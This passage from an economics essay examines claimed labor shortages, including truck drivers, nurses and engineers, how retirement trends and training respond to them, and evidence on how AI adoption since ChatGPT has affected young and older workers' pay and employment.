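The shortage is larger when employers react to it less strongly. Suppose demand for engineers grows 4 percent a year, and employers raise pay by 1 percent a year for each point of the gap between the number of engineers they want and the number they have. With the elasticities used above, the gap settles at 5 percent and pay rises 5 percent a year, because each year's raise then closes 4 points of the gap while growing demand adds 4. If employers react half as strongly, pay still rises 5 percent a year, but the gap is 10 percent.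 Once demand stops growing, the 5 percent gap halves in about ten months and the 10 percent gap in about 21.

A dynamic shortage therefore still requires pay to rise, and an occupation with stagnant relative pay fails both this test and Blank and Stigler's. Under the same model, if AI kept reducing the demand for some kind of work by 4 percent a year and pay adjusted slowly, there would be a surplus of workers for as long as the technology kept improving.

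### The truck driver shortage

The longest-running American claim of a labor shortage concerns truck drivers. Trade publications have reported one since the late 1980s. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the industry's main trade group, commissioned a study in 2005 that predicted a shortfall of 111,000 drivers in 2014. Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage* (2019) cites a later ATA forecast of 174,000 by 2026, and another put the figure at 160,000 by 2028.

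These forecasts project the gap between the demand for workers and their supply in a single occupation. For the 2005 study, the consultancy Global Insight projected the demand for truck drivers with a model of the US economy, and the supply from the share of each demographic group that had driven trucks in the past. The study stated that the shortfall would appear "in the absence of substantial market adjustments".

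In *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2018), the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco used US government surveys from 2003 to 2017 to check whether this labor market works normally. They found some signs of a tight market. Unemployment among male truck drivers averaged 5.5 percent, compared with 8.1 percent among all male blue-collar workers. Drivers of heavy trucks earned more than other blue-collar workers throughout.

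But drivers' pay lead had narrowed from 10 percent in 2003 to 6 percent in 2016, and their real pay had not grown, which is hard to reconcile with a long shortage. Burks and Monaco also found that people moved in and out of the occupation in response to pay, as economists would expect. Among men who changed occupation, those who could expect to earn more as drivers had about 30 percent higher odds of becoming drivers. Drivers were less likely than men in most other occupations to leave their occupation.

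Bob Costello, the ATA's chief economist, replied that these averages missed the point because the shortage was mostly in long-distance truckload firms, which carry full trailers from one customer to another. These firms employ only about a fifth of heavy-truck drivers. In *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) therefore applied both pay tests to these firms separately.

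Hourly earnings in long-distance freight had been below those in residential construction, a common alternative for truckers, since about 2000, though the two nearly met for a short period in 2011 and 2012. By Blank and Stigler's test, this pattern does not indicate a shortage. Arrow and Capron's model of shortages requires steadily rising demand, but freight prices moved in cycles. Training time does not explain a shortage that lasts for decades either, because most courses for the required license take six or seven weeks.

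Burks and colleagues trace the vacancies to turnover. From 1996 to 2023, drivers left large truckload firms at an average rate of 92.7 percent a year. The average was 11.8 percent among long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload firms, which combine small shipments and run between their own terminals, and 15 percent at companies that run their own fleets. Truckload drivers have irregular hours, spend long periods away from home, and earn by the mile, so a traffic jam or a slow warehouse costs them money.

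A truckload firm with 100 drivers and this rate of turnover has to hire about 93 people a year to stay the same size. If each seat stays empty for two weeks, three or four of its trucks have no driver at any given time, however many qualified drivers the country has. The firm could keep more drivers by paying them more or by planning routes that got them home regularly. Burks and colleagues use a cost model to show that accepting some turnover is cheaper than avoiding it altogether. Customers choose mainly on price, so a firm that spent more than its rivals on keeping drivers would risk losing business.

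The 2005 forecast also made it possible to test what happens when demand does rise. Trucking firms complained of a shortage in 2014. Pay then rose, more people entered the occupation, and turnover had fallen by 2016 as the freight market slowed. Real hourly pay in long-distance freight rose 11 percent between September 2009 and February 2016, and employment grew 15.7 percent from its April 2010 low. Employment probably responded so strongly partly because the recession had left many people looking for work. An occupation can also recruit from other occupations, which an entire economy cannot do. Supply elasticities for single occupations are therefore usually well above 0.3 when training is short.

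Both sides of this dispute have a stake in how many people apply for trucking jobs. The ATA, whose members benefit from a larger pool of applicants, wants Congress to let teenagers drive trucks across state lines. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) represents drivers, who benefit from a smaller pool. Lockridge (2019), in *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage*, summarizes OOIDA's view that trucking has a shortage of pay and "an abundance of poor treatment". OOIDA's *The Churn* (2025) adds that drivers' real wages stagnated or fell for decades as unions lost influence.

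The evidence favors the drivers' explanation. However, no public data series covers only long-distance truckload drivers, so the comparison with construction includes office staff and some drivers from other segments. Burks and colleagues also accept that short-term shortages have occurred, but they reject the idea of a long-term shortage that higher pay cannot fix.

### Pay and jobs since ChatGPT

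The same tests can show whether AI is reducing demand for workers. Lower demand should reduce pay, employment or both, depending on how easily pay can change.

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at a fixed set of firms through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and it does not measure jobs lost.

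Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew about 10 percent in the three least exposed groups. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups. This gap was 15 percent in data through July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew about 6 percent.

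Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Starting pay for newly hired young workers, whom a fall in demand should affect first, had no clear link to exposure.

This is far from what freely moving wages would produce. If a 1 percent pay cut in exposed occupations, relative to others, led 2 percent of young workers to go elsewhere, a 19 percent relative fall in employment would go with a relative pay cut of about 10 percent. Pay may simply be slow to fall, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, or young people may switch occupations so easily that pay in exposed jobs cannot fall far below pay elsewhere. But switching has not made up for the lost jobs, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2 percent while employment in every older age group grew.

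AI may also raise pay in some jobs and lower it in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who treat jobs as bundles of tasks. When a machine takes over a job's simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, although fewer people may do it. Pay falls when the machine takes over the expert tasks. The two effects could roughly cancel out on average. Base pay data also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI.

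Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a similar pattern in public data. Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, compared industries from fall 2022 onward:

| | Employment | Average weekly wage (not adjusted for inflation) |
|---|---|---|
| All US industries | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| Most exposed tenth of industries | −1% | +8.5% |
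| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

Across 205 occupations, Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth until he accounted for the pay gap between experienced workers and beginners. In occupations where experience brings no extra pay, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure, while in those where it brings the most, wage growth was about 0.2 points higher. Davis concludes that AI can replace people with only textbook knowledge while making their experienced colleagues more valuable.

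His figures are averages, which rise when firms stop hiring beginners. Suppose a firm has 80 experienced workers earning $100,000 and 20 juniors earning $70,000. If the number of juniors falls to 10, the firm's average pay rises by 2.8 percent even though nobody has received a raise.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that average real hourly earnings rose by about 2 percent in occupations whose exposure to AI had increased more. They attribute the rise to a change in who works in those occupations rather than to higher pay for the same workers, and they call it the least robust of their main estimates. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, also report that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Because average pay can rise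 when the workforce changes, these increases are weak evidence that AI has raised demand for the workers who remain, though they count against a broad fall in demand for them.

### The Danish evidence

Denmark provides the best check on whether firms that use AI are the ones changing pay or hiring. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching. It linked their answers to official records of their earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar nonusers before and after November 2022.

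Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than comparable nonusers, but the gap predated ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The result also held for people who used chatbots daily or said the tools saved them more than an hour a day.

Slow-moving wages cannot fully explain the lack of an effect on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect for Danish teachers, whose pay is bargained centrally, or for software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate individually. Earnings also varied a great deal between similar workers, so pay could have changed. AI did change the work itself, as most users put the time they saved into other tasks and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output.

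The same study confirms that employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too. If workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were replacing junior workers with AI, employment should have fallen more there, but it did not. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American decline.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study has two limits. First, if firms hold back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, firms without chatbots will cut jobs too, and comparing them with firms that have chatbots will miss the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility, but their checks for spillovers between firms found little. Second, the Danish data end in December 2024. In the American payroll data, the gap for young workers kept widening for another 18 months, while AI systems became much more capable.

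### Hiring, pay and rival explanations

So far, the American labor market has adjusted to AI through hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers had become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that this drop was no smaller in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with little exposure. The employment gap between those occupations therefore opened because fewer young people were hired into the exposed ones. Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* reports a similar change in Texas. By early 2025, online job postings there had fallen about 8 percent for occupations in which AI could automate 10 percentage points more of the tasks, compared with less exposed occupations in the same industry. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found the link between exposure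 and falling employment only among younger workers, and they expect only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

It is less certain how much of this was caused by AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and test several other explanations. The table shows how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each explanation. These estimates come from firms the researchers could follow back to 2018.

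| Allowing for | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, explain almost nothing. Education explains about half, and the last estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller figures are closer to AI's effect if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, controlling for education removes part of that effect.

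The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed in 2020 relative to other occupations, then declined, and some of the decline came before ChatGPT. By November 2022, their relative employment in these occupations was back to about its 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal would have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

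The size of the effect may also be specific to ADP's customers, which are larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey gap could be zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

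AI is probably responsible for part of the fall in hiring, but the evidence does not settle whether it is responsible for most of it. The evidence that pay has not been the main adjustment is stronger, since the payroll records, the Dallas figures and the Danish registers all agree. Pay may still follow, however. Among people who stayed with the same employer, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that real base pay had grown more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, at all ages. The difference is small compared with the gap in young people's employment, but it is what we would expect to see in the early years if inflation were slowly eroding pay.

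## Retirement

Older workers can respond to scarce labor by retiring later, but popular warnings of a retirement wave were based on the assumption that baby boomers would retire at about the same ages as their parents. In 2002, 82% of Americans aged 45 to 54 were in the labor force, as were 62% of those aged 55 to 64 and 20% of those aged 65 to 74. If these rates never changed, every 100 boomers would supply 62 fewer workers at 65 to 74 than at 45 to 54.

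According to Knowledge at Wharton, Cappelli thought in 2003 that it was unrealistic to expect boomers to quit at 65, because many would keep working, even if they changed the kind of work they did. Labor force participation among older people did rise, reaching 27 percent for those aged 65 to 74 by 2012. At that rate, 100 boomers would supply 55 fewer workers instead of 62, so even a large change in behavior reduced the loss by only about a tenth.

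### Why people worked longer

Toossi (2004) noted in *Labor force projections to 2012* that labor force participation among men aged 65 to 74 rose between 1992 and 2002, reversing a trend toward earlier retirement that dated back to 1890.

One reason workers began retiring later was the change in company pensions. Between 1950 and 1980, more employers offered defined benefit plans, which pay a set pension from a certain age. Workers usually got the most from these plans by retiring as soon as they were eligible. Employers then moved to defined contribution plans, in which workers build up an investment account and gain from each extra year of saving. These made up about 20 percent of plans in 1981 and nearly 60 percent in 2000.

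Congress also raised the age at which people can draw a full pension from Social Security, the federal pension system. That age rose from 65 for people born in 1937 or earlier to 66 for those born between 1943 and 1954, and to 67 for those born in 1960 or later. People can still claim a reduced pension from age 62. A worker who claims at 62 gets 80 percent of the full pension if the full age is 65, and 70 percent if it is 67. In 2000, Congress stopped cutting the benefits of people aged 65 to 69 who went on earning.

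The timing suggests that the higher pension age was only part of the cause. Participation among people aged 65 to 69 rose from 20.6 percent in 1992 to 26.1 percent in 2002, before anyone subject to the new age had turned 65. It rose by a similar amount, 6 points, over the next decade. Among men aged 75 to 79, participation rose from 10.2 percent in 2002 to 15.9 percent in 2012, although all of these men were born too early for the change to affect them.

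Better health, more education and less physical work probably helped older people stay in work, though their separate effects are hard to measure. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the type of job matters. Among workers aged 55 and over, 14.1 percent of those in jobs with below-median AI exposure had stopped working a year later, compared with 11.7 percent in jobs above the median. The more exposed jobs involve less physical work and pay better, and about half the people in them have a bachelor's degree, compared with just over a quarter in the less exposed jobs.

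Another part of the rise came from women born between about 1938 and 1947, who had worked more in middle age than earlier generations of women, and not from a change in retirement habits. Participation among women aged 45 to 54 rose from 61.6 percent in 1982 to 72.6 percent in 1992, when this generation was in that age group. By 2002 they were aged 55 to 64, and participation at those ages was 55.2 percent, up from 46.5 percent ten years earlier. Increases of this kind end once each new generation of women works about as much as the last.

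### How many workers later retirement added

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected boomers to retire later than their parents had. In 2004, it projected that participation among people aged 65 and over would rise from 13.2 percent in 2002 to 15.9 percent in 2012. It also expected higher participation among younger adults. The table compares its projections with the results for 2012, using the BLS evaluation by age and the participation rates in Toossi (2013), *Labor force projections to 2022*.

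| Age | Projected workers (millions) | Actual workers (millions) | Difference (millions) | Projected participation rate | Actual participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 24.4 | 21.3 | −3.1 | 64.4% | 54.9% |
| 25 to 54 | 106.9 | 101.3 | −5.6 | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| 55 to 64 | 24.6 | 24.7 | +0.1 | 65.1% | 64.5% |
| 65 and older | 6.4 | 7.7 | +1.3 | 15.9% | 18.5% |

BLS underestimated the number of workers at every age from 65 up. For example, it projected 3.89 million workers aged 65 to 69, and there were 4.43 million. Most of the 1.3 million extra workers aged 65 and over came from higher participation than BLS had projected, and about 0.2 million came from a larger older population.

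But there were 8.7 million fewer workers under 55 than projected, so the extra older workers made up for only about a sixth of the shortfall. The recession was one cause. Another was that more teenagers and young adults stayed in school, which Toossi considered the main reason youth participation fell. The recession was not the whole explanation, because BLS had also overestimated overall participation for 2000, at the end of a long boom. *Evaluating the BLS labor force projections to 2000* (Fullerton 2003) found that four of the five BLS projections for that year were too high.

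Comparing the results with a projection that already included some later retirement understates the effect of later retirement. A better baseline is the labor force the United States would have had in 2012 if each age group had kept its 2002 participation rate. Compared with that baseline, higher participation added about 2.2 million workers aged 65 and over and 1 million aged 55 to 64. Women accounted for roughly three-fifths of these additional workers. Lower participation among people under 55 removed about 5.6 million workers.

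An extra 3.2 million workers is about 2 percent of the labor force, a real adjustment but a small one compared with the forecast shortages. Herman predicted a shortage of 10 million workers for 2010. To supply that many, people aged 65 and over would have needed a participation rate of about 37 percent in 2012, twice the actual rate. Their participation rate rose by 40 percent in ten years, far less than the 90 to 120 percent that Herman had cited as necessary in some older groups. He was wrong about the shortage, but his doubt that later retirement could contribute much was reasonable.

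### When the trend slowed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) then assumed in its projections that more people would retire later. *Labor force projections to 2018* (Toossi, 2009) has the subtitle "older workers staying more active". The BLS evaluation for 2014 already shows slightly fewer workers aged 65 and over than projected. The table shows the actual labor force minus the projected one, in millions, for four target years.

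| Target year | Under 55 | 55 to 64 | 65 and older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −8.7 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −7.3 |
| 2014 | −5.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −6.2 |
| 2016 | −3.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −5.0 |
| 2018 | −2.4 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −4.8 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) underestimated the number of older workers only once. It projected 10.1 million workers aged 65 and over for 2016 and counted 9.3 million. For 2018 it projected 11.1 million, and the actual number was 10.0 million. The number of older workers was still growing, mainly because baby boomers were reaching 65, but the participation rate of people 65 and over was not rising as fast as BLS had assumed. BLS also compares its projections with a naive model, which is estimated from past data. That model's projection for this age group was too low for 2012 and too high for 2018, so the errors probably came from a change in the trend,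 which any method based on past data would have missed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a labor force of 163.5 million for 2022, close to the actual 164.3 million, but probably overestimated the number of older workers. Toossi had projected that people aged 65 and over would make up 13.5 million of the total, or 8.2 percent. In BLS's *Chart 5. Age group as a percentage of the overall labor force*, their share in 2023 was only 6.7 percent. If the share was about the same in 2022, there were around 11 million of them, 2.5 million fewer than projected, and more than 3 million extra workers under 65 offset the shortfall.

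Eleven million is about 19 percent of the projected population aged 65 and over, so labor force participation had barely risen since 2012. Toossi had expected it to reach 23 percent. The pandemic probably explains some of the shortfall, but older workers were already below projection in 2014, 2016 and 2018.

This history casts doubt on the idea that labor shortages keep older people at work. Their labor force participation rose by more than 5 percentage points between 2002 and 2012, even though unemployment was 8.1 percent at the end of that period. It hardly changed over the next ten years, although employers were competing much harder for staff by the end. Changes in pensions and women's careers fit this pattern better than employers' need for workers does. Losses in the 2008 financial crisis may also have led some people to delay retirement. Later retirement did reduce the predicted gap,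 but mostly for reasons unrelated to the demand for workers.

### AI and older workers

AI could lead people to retire earlier or later. Sanzenbacher, an economist at Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, describes three possibilities. AI may replace older workers, who then look for other work or leave the labor force. The pressure to learn new tools may lead some to retire. Or AI may take over the duller tasks and make the rest of the job more productive, better paid and more interesting, so that people stay longer. He cites research on personal computers that found evidence for the last two. Computers may have led some people to retire early, while people comfortable using them worked longer.

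To see which effect is stronger so far, Sanzenbacher used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Households take part for four months, drop out for eight, and return for four more. He compared workers aged 55 and over in their fourth and last months in the survey, which are a year apart. His sample covered people first interviewed from January 2014 to April 2025. He left out self-employed people, anyone whose year spanned the release of ChatGPT, and anyone whose last interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021, when the pandemic distorted employment.

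He then gave each worker's occupation an exposure score from 0 to 100, developed by the Digital Planet initiative at Tufts University. The score combines estimates of how many tasks large language models could speed up by more than half, how many suit machine learning, and how well AI can mimic the abilities a job requires. Web designers score 100 and computer programmers 97, while orderlies score 4. The average is 54, with a standard deviation of 18.

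Before ChatGPT's release, older workers whose jobs scored one standard deviation higher on AI exposure were 0.55 percentage points less likely to have stopped working a year later, after Sanzenbacher adjusted for education, pay, family circumstances and other differences. After the release, this difference shrank by 0.50 points and almost disappeared.

Sanzenbacher also estimated how exits changed in particular occupations. The table shows the predicted share of older workers who stop working within a year.

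| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 2% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% | 9% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 16% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 22% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 28% |

These are predictions, not separate measurements for each job, from a model in which the change depends on the exposure score. Programmers are still less likely than painters to stop working.

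About half of the extra exits were into unemployment. For each standard deviation of exposure, the chance of being unemployed rose by 0.28 points, and the chance of being out of the labor force also rose by 0.28. These don't add up to the total of 0.50 because of the statistical method. Only the unemployment figure and the total were statistically significant, at the fairly lenient 10 percent level. The chance that someone had stopped working and described themselves as retired rose by 0.02 points, so there is little sign yet that AI is sending large numbers of people into what they call retirement.

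Sanzenbacher urges caution about the result. Cuts to government research funding under the Trump administration may have hit AI-exposed jobs especially hard, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is. A boom in AI start-ups may be supporting demand for jobs such as data scientist, which would hide some of the effect. He also had to match two lists of occupations, and errors in the match could make the effect look smaller.

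Another difficulty is that most of Sanzenbacher's "before" period falls before the pandemic. Remote work and higher interest rates also changed office jobs between the two periods, and he did not adjust for them as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for younger workers. They found no employment gap among experienced workers comparable to the one among 22-to-25-year-olds, which is compatible with Sanzenbacher's result because the effect he found is modest. An occupation two standard deviations more exposed would lose an extra 1 percent of its older workers a year, or about 3 percent over three years if employers hired no replacements, compared with the 19 percent gap for young workers.

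Pizzinelli and Tavares, economists at the International Monetary Fund, are more hopeful about older workers' jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* separates jobs that AI is likely to support, such as judge and lawyer, from jobs it is more likely to replace, such as telemarketer and legal assistant. Workers with degrees tend to move from the second group to the first as they age, so older workers should gain more from AI on average. But older people who lose a job stay unemployed longer, are less likely to change occupation, industry or location, and have fewer years left to benefit from training. The classification is a judgment about what AI is likely to do, whereas Sanzenbacher measured what happened to workers, and his evidence so far points to more exits in exposed jobs.

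### How retirement hides displacement

Some of these exits would not appear in the unemployment rate. BLS classes people who are not working and have not looked for work in the past four weeks as "not in the labor force" (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). A worker who loses a job to AI and retires is therefore no longer counted as unemployed, even if they would have preferred to keep working.

Suppose a town has a labor force of 1,000, of whom 40 are unemployed. AI then displaces 50 older workers. Employment falls from 960 to 910 whatever they do next, but the unemployment rate depends on how many of them look for work:

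| What the 50 workers do | Unemployed | Labor force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All look for work | 90 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 20 look, 30 retire | 60 | 970 | 6.2% |
| All retire | 40 | 950 | 4.2% |

The share of each age group that is working is a better measure, since it falls by the same amount in all three cases. But it does not show whether people were pushed out or were glad to go. Sanzenbacher cites research he co-wrote showing that involuntary job loss often leads to early retirement. A survey that asked people why they left work would be more useful than one that recorded only whether they were retired.

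During most of the 1980s, according to Toossi, companies cutting staff often offered older workers early pensions and lump sums. Labor force participation among men aged 55 to 64 fell from 70.2 percent in 1982 to 67.0 percent in 1992. At the 1982 rate, about 300,000 more men of that age would have been working or looking for work in 1992. Some of them had wanted to retire, and none were included in the unemployment rate.

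Whether displaced workers can retire now depends on their pensions and savings. A worker with a defined benefit pension could often leave with a guaranteed income, but one with a retirement account has only what is in it. Social Security is not available until 62, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, usually begins at 65. A 57-year-old without savings therefore has to look for work. Older workers in jobs more exposed to AI earn an average of $1,410 a week, compared with $869 in less exposed jobs, so they are more likely to have enough money to retire. If AI displaces mainly well-paid people near retirement, the unemployment rate will reflect less of the job loss than if it displaces low-paid people.

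Early retirement could absorb only a limited surplus of workers. If labor force participation among people aged 55 and over had fallen back to its 2002 level in 2012, the labor force would have shrunk by about 2 percent. That would offset about a fifth of a 10 percent fall in demand for workers. Early retirement would also leave more people living on reduced pensions for longer.

Pressure on public pensions may lead people to retire later. Sanzenbacher, in *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, writes that the Social Security trust fund will run out in 2032, after which benefits would fall by 22 percent unless Congress acts. A worker who claimed at 62 with a full pension age of 67 would then receive about 55 percent of today's full pension. Congress may instead raise the pension age, and one proposal would do so only for the top 40 percent of earners. That may have been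 reasonable when well-paid workers could expect to work longer, but Sanzenbacher points out that they are also the most exposed to AI.

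## Training and choice of occupation

When pay in an occupation rises, students train for it and workers in other fields retrain. This can add far more labor than later retirement does, since a new graduate may work for 40 years while a delayed retirement adds only two or three. But training takes time, so new workers arrive years after the pay rise that attracted them. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) models how this delay affects a labor market.

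### The cobweb model

Suppose a country has 100,000 engineers earning $80,000 each. Every $1,000 rise in pay leads employers to want 1,000 fewer engineers and, four years later, brings 800 more people into the profession. Then the government starts a space program, and employers want 18,000 more engineers at any given pay.

Training an engineer takes four years, so employers bid for the existing 100,000 until pay reaches $98,000. At that salary, 14,400 extra people choose to study engineering. When they graduate four years later, employers will hire them all only if pay drops to $83,600. Lower pay discourages new students and leads some engineers to leave the field, so after another four years engineers are scarce again.

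| Year | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 100,000 | $80,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | $98,000 |
| 4 | 114,400 | $83,600 |
| 8 | 102,900 | $95,100 |
| 12 | 112,100 | $85,900 |
| Eventually | 108,000 | $90,000 |

On a supply and demand diagram, the path circles inward like a spider's web. Each swing is 80 percent as large as the last because supply responds 0.8 times as strongly as demand. If supply responded more strongly than demand, the swings would grow. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market*, which uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as its example, notes that talk of a "glut" is likely about four years after complaints of "shortages". In the example, demand does not change between the shortage and the glut.

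Kuehn and Salzman say engineering is especially prone to these cycles because the course is long and highly prescribed and firms cannot easily substitute other skills. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986. Its model closely matched actual enrollment, which depended partly on engineers' starting salaries relative to other graduates' pay.

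### Whether students look ahead

The model depends on students expecting today's pay to last. The careers organization 80,000 Hours questions this assumption in *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, since students could learn from earlier cycles. If the students in the example had worked out that pay would settle at $90,000, only 8,000 more would have trained. Employers would still have been short of engineers for four years, but no glut would have followed.

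Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested this. In their model, the number of new students depends on the earnings they expect over a career, the appeal of other professions, and how many people entered the year before. In an earlier version, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, the two economists tried assuming that students look only at current pay, as in the cobweb model, or at past pay, estimated future pay, or both. Forward-looking expectations fit the data reasonably well. Enrollment was very sensitive to career prospects, and people were less likely to enroll when engineering schools already had many students.

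Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidize training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than students and employers do. Participants in a workshop on an earlier version of the paper had some doubts, because the model left out immigration, doctoral training takes much longer than a first degree, and turning points in demand are much harder to forecast than trends. Students who look ahead avoid the cobweb cycle of shortages and surpluses only if their forecasts are right.

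Students can also switch fields late, which shortens the delay. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Higher Education for Science and Engineering* (1989), written for Congress, reported that 20 percent of science and engineering majors had not planned on those subjects in high school. Science and engineering had accounted for about 30 percent of all bachelor's degrees for three decades, but the split between fields changed with students' interests and the job market. The National Science Foundation's shortfall estimate was based on a similarly steady overall share, so it missed these shifts between fields.

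### The nurse forecast of 2000

American nursing is the best-documented case of training closing a predicted shortage. *Implications of an Aging Registered Nurse Workforce* (Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach, 2000) predicted that the number of registered nurses would peak in 2012 and then shrink, leaving the country nearly 20 percent short by 2020.

Their method was more careful than the subtractions behind the forecasts of economy-wide shortages. For each age and birth year, they multiplied the population by the tendency of people born in that year to become nurses and by the tendency of nurses to be working at that age. They estimated both tendencies from surveys of 60,386 nurses between 1973 and 1998. Women born around 1955 had gone into nursing in large numbers. Those born later had more careers open to them, and the 1970 generation seemed likely to supply 35 percent fewer nurses at age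 45. In a test using data up to 1988, the model predicted that the workforce would grow 43 percent by 1998, and it grew 35 percent.

The two most important assumptions Buerhaus and colleagues made were that future generations would enter nursing at the same rate as people then in their mid-twenties, and that a change in pay would not affect how much existing nurses worked. They tested the first and found that 10 percent more entrants would make the 2020 workforce only 4.5 percent larger. Avoiding a shortage would require every future generation to choose nursing as often as people born in the 1950s had. They considered the decline in entry a permanent shift that was unlikely to reverse in the following few years.

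The decline in young people entering nursing reversed almost at once. The number of nurses aged 23 to 26 rose from 102,000 in 2002 to about 165,000 in 2009, according to *Registered Nurse Supply Grows Faster Than Projected Amid Surge In New Entrants* (Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger, 2011). Many others entered in their late twenties and thirties, often through two-year degrees or accelerated courses for people who already had a degree. People born around 1990 were over 30 percent more likely to become nurses than those born in 1955, which more than met the condition for avoiding a shortage.

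The table compares the forecasts for 2020 with the count for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. The need for 2.8 million nurses is a 2002 estimate for 2020 by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that projects health care staffing. All figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time nurses count as one.

| | Nurses (millions) | Compared with estimated need |
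|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2000 | 2.05 | 760,000 short |
| Forecast revised in 2007 | 2.47 | 340,000 short |
| Actual, 2019 | 3.19 | about 390,000 above |

The estimate of need was also a forecast, which HRSA had raised by 20 percent. With the older estimate, the first forecast shortage was a little over 400,000. The actual supply in 2019 exceeded both estimates of need.

### What closed the gap

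By 2012 the United States had 2.7 million nurses, half a million more than forecast in 2000. Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger (2014), in *Registered Nurses Are Delaying Retirement*, attribute more than half of the difference to new graduates. The number of people graduating from nursing programs rose from about 74,000 in 2002 to 181,000 in 2012.

Later retirement explains perhaps a quarter of the forecast error. Before 1991, 47 of every 100 nurses working at age 50 were still working at 62. After that, 74 were. Without this change, the 2012 workforce would have been 136,000 smaller, although the original forecast had included a small part of the effect.

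Nurses also work more when jobs are scarce elsewhere. Each one-point rise in the national unemployment rate is associated with about 25,000 more nurses at work. Unemployment was 3.5 points higher in 2012 than in 2007, which suggests that the weak economy added roughly 90,000 nurses to the workforce.

When hospitals raised pay in 2002, the first people to respond were already trained as nurses. Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach (2003) found that older nurses supplied two-thirds of that year's increase in nurse employment and foreign-born nurses the rest. Younger women and men began to enter nursing in larger numbers in 2003. Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach (2004), in *New Signs Of A Strengthening U.S. Nurse Labor Market?*, credited higher pay, high unemployment elsewhere and recruitment campaigns.

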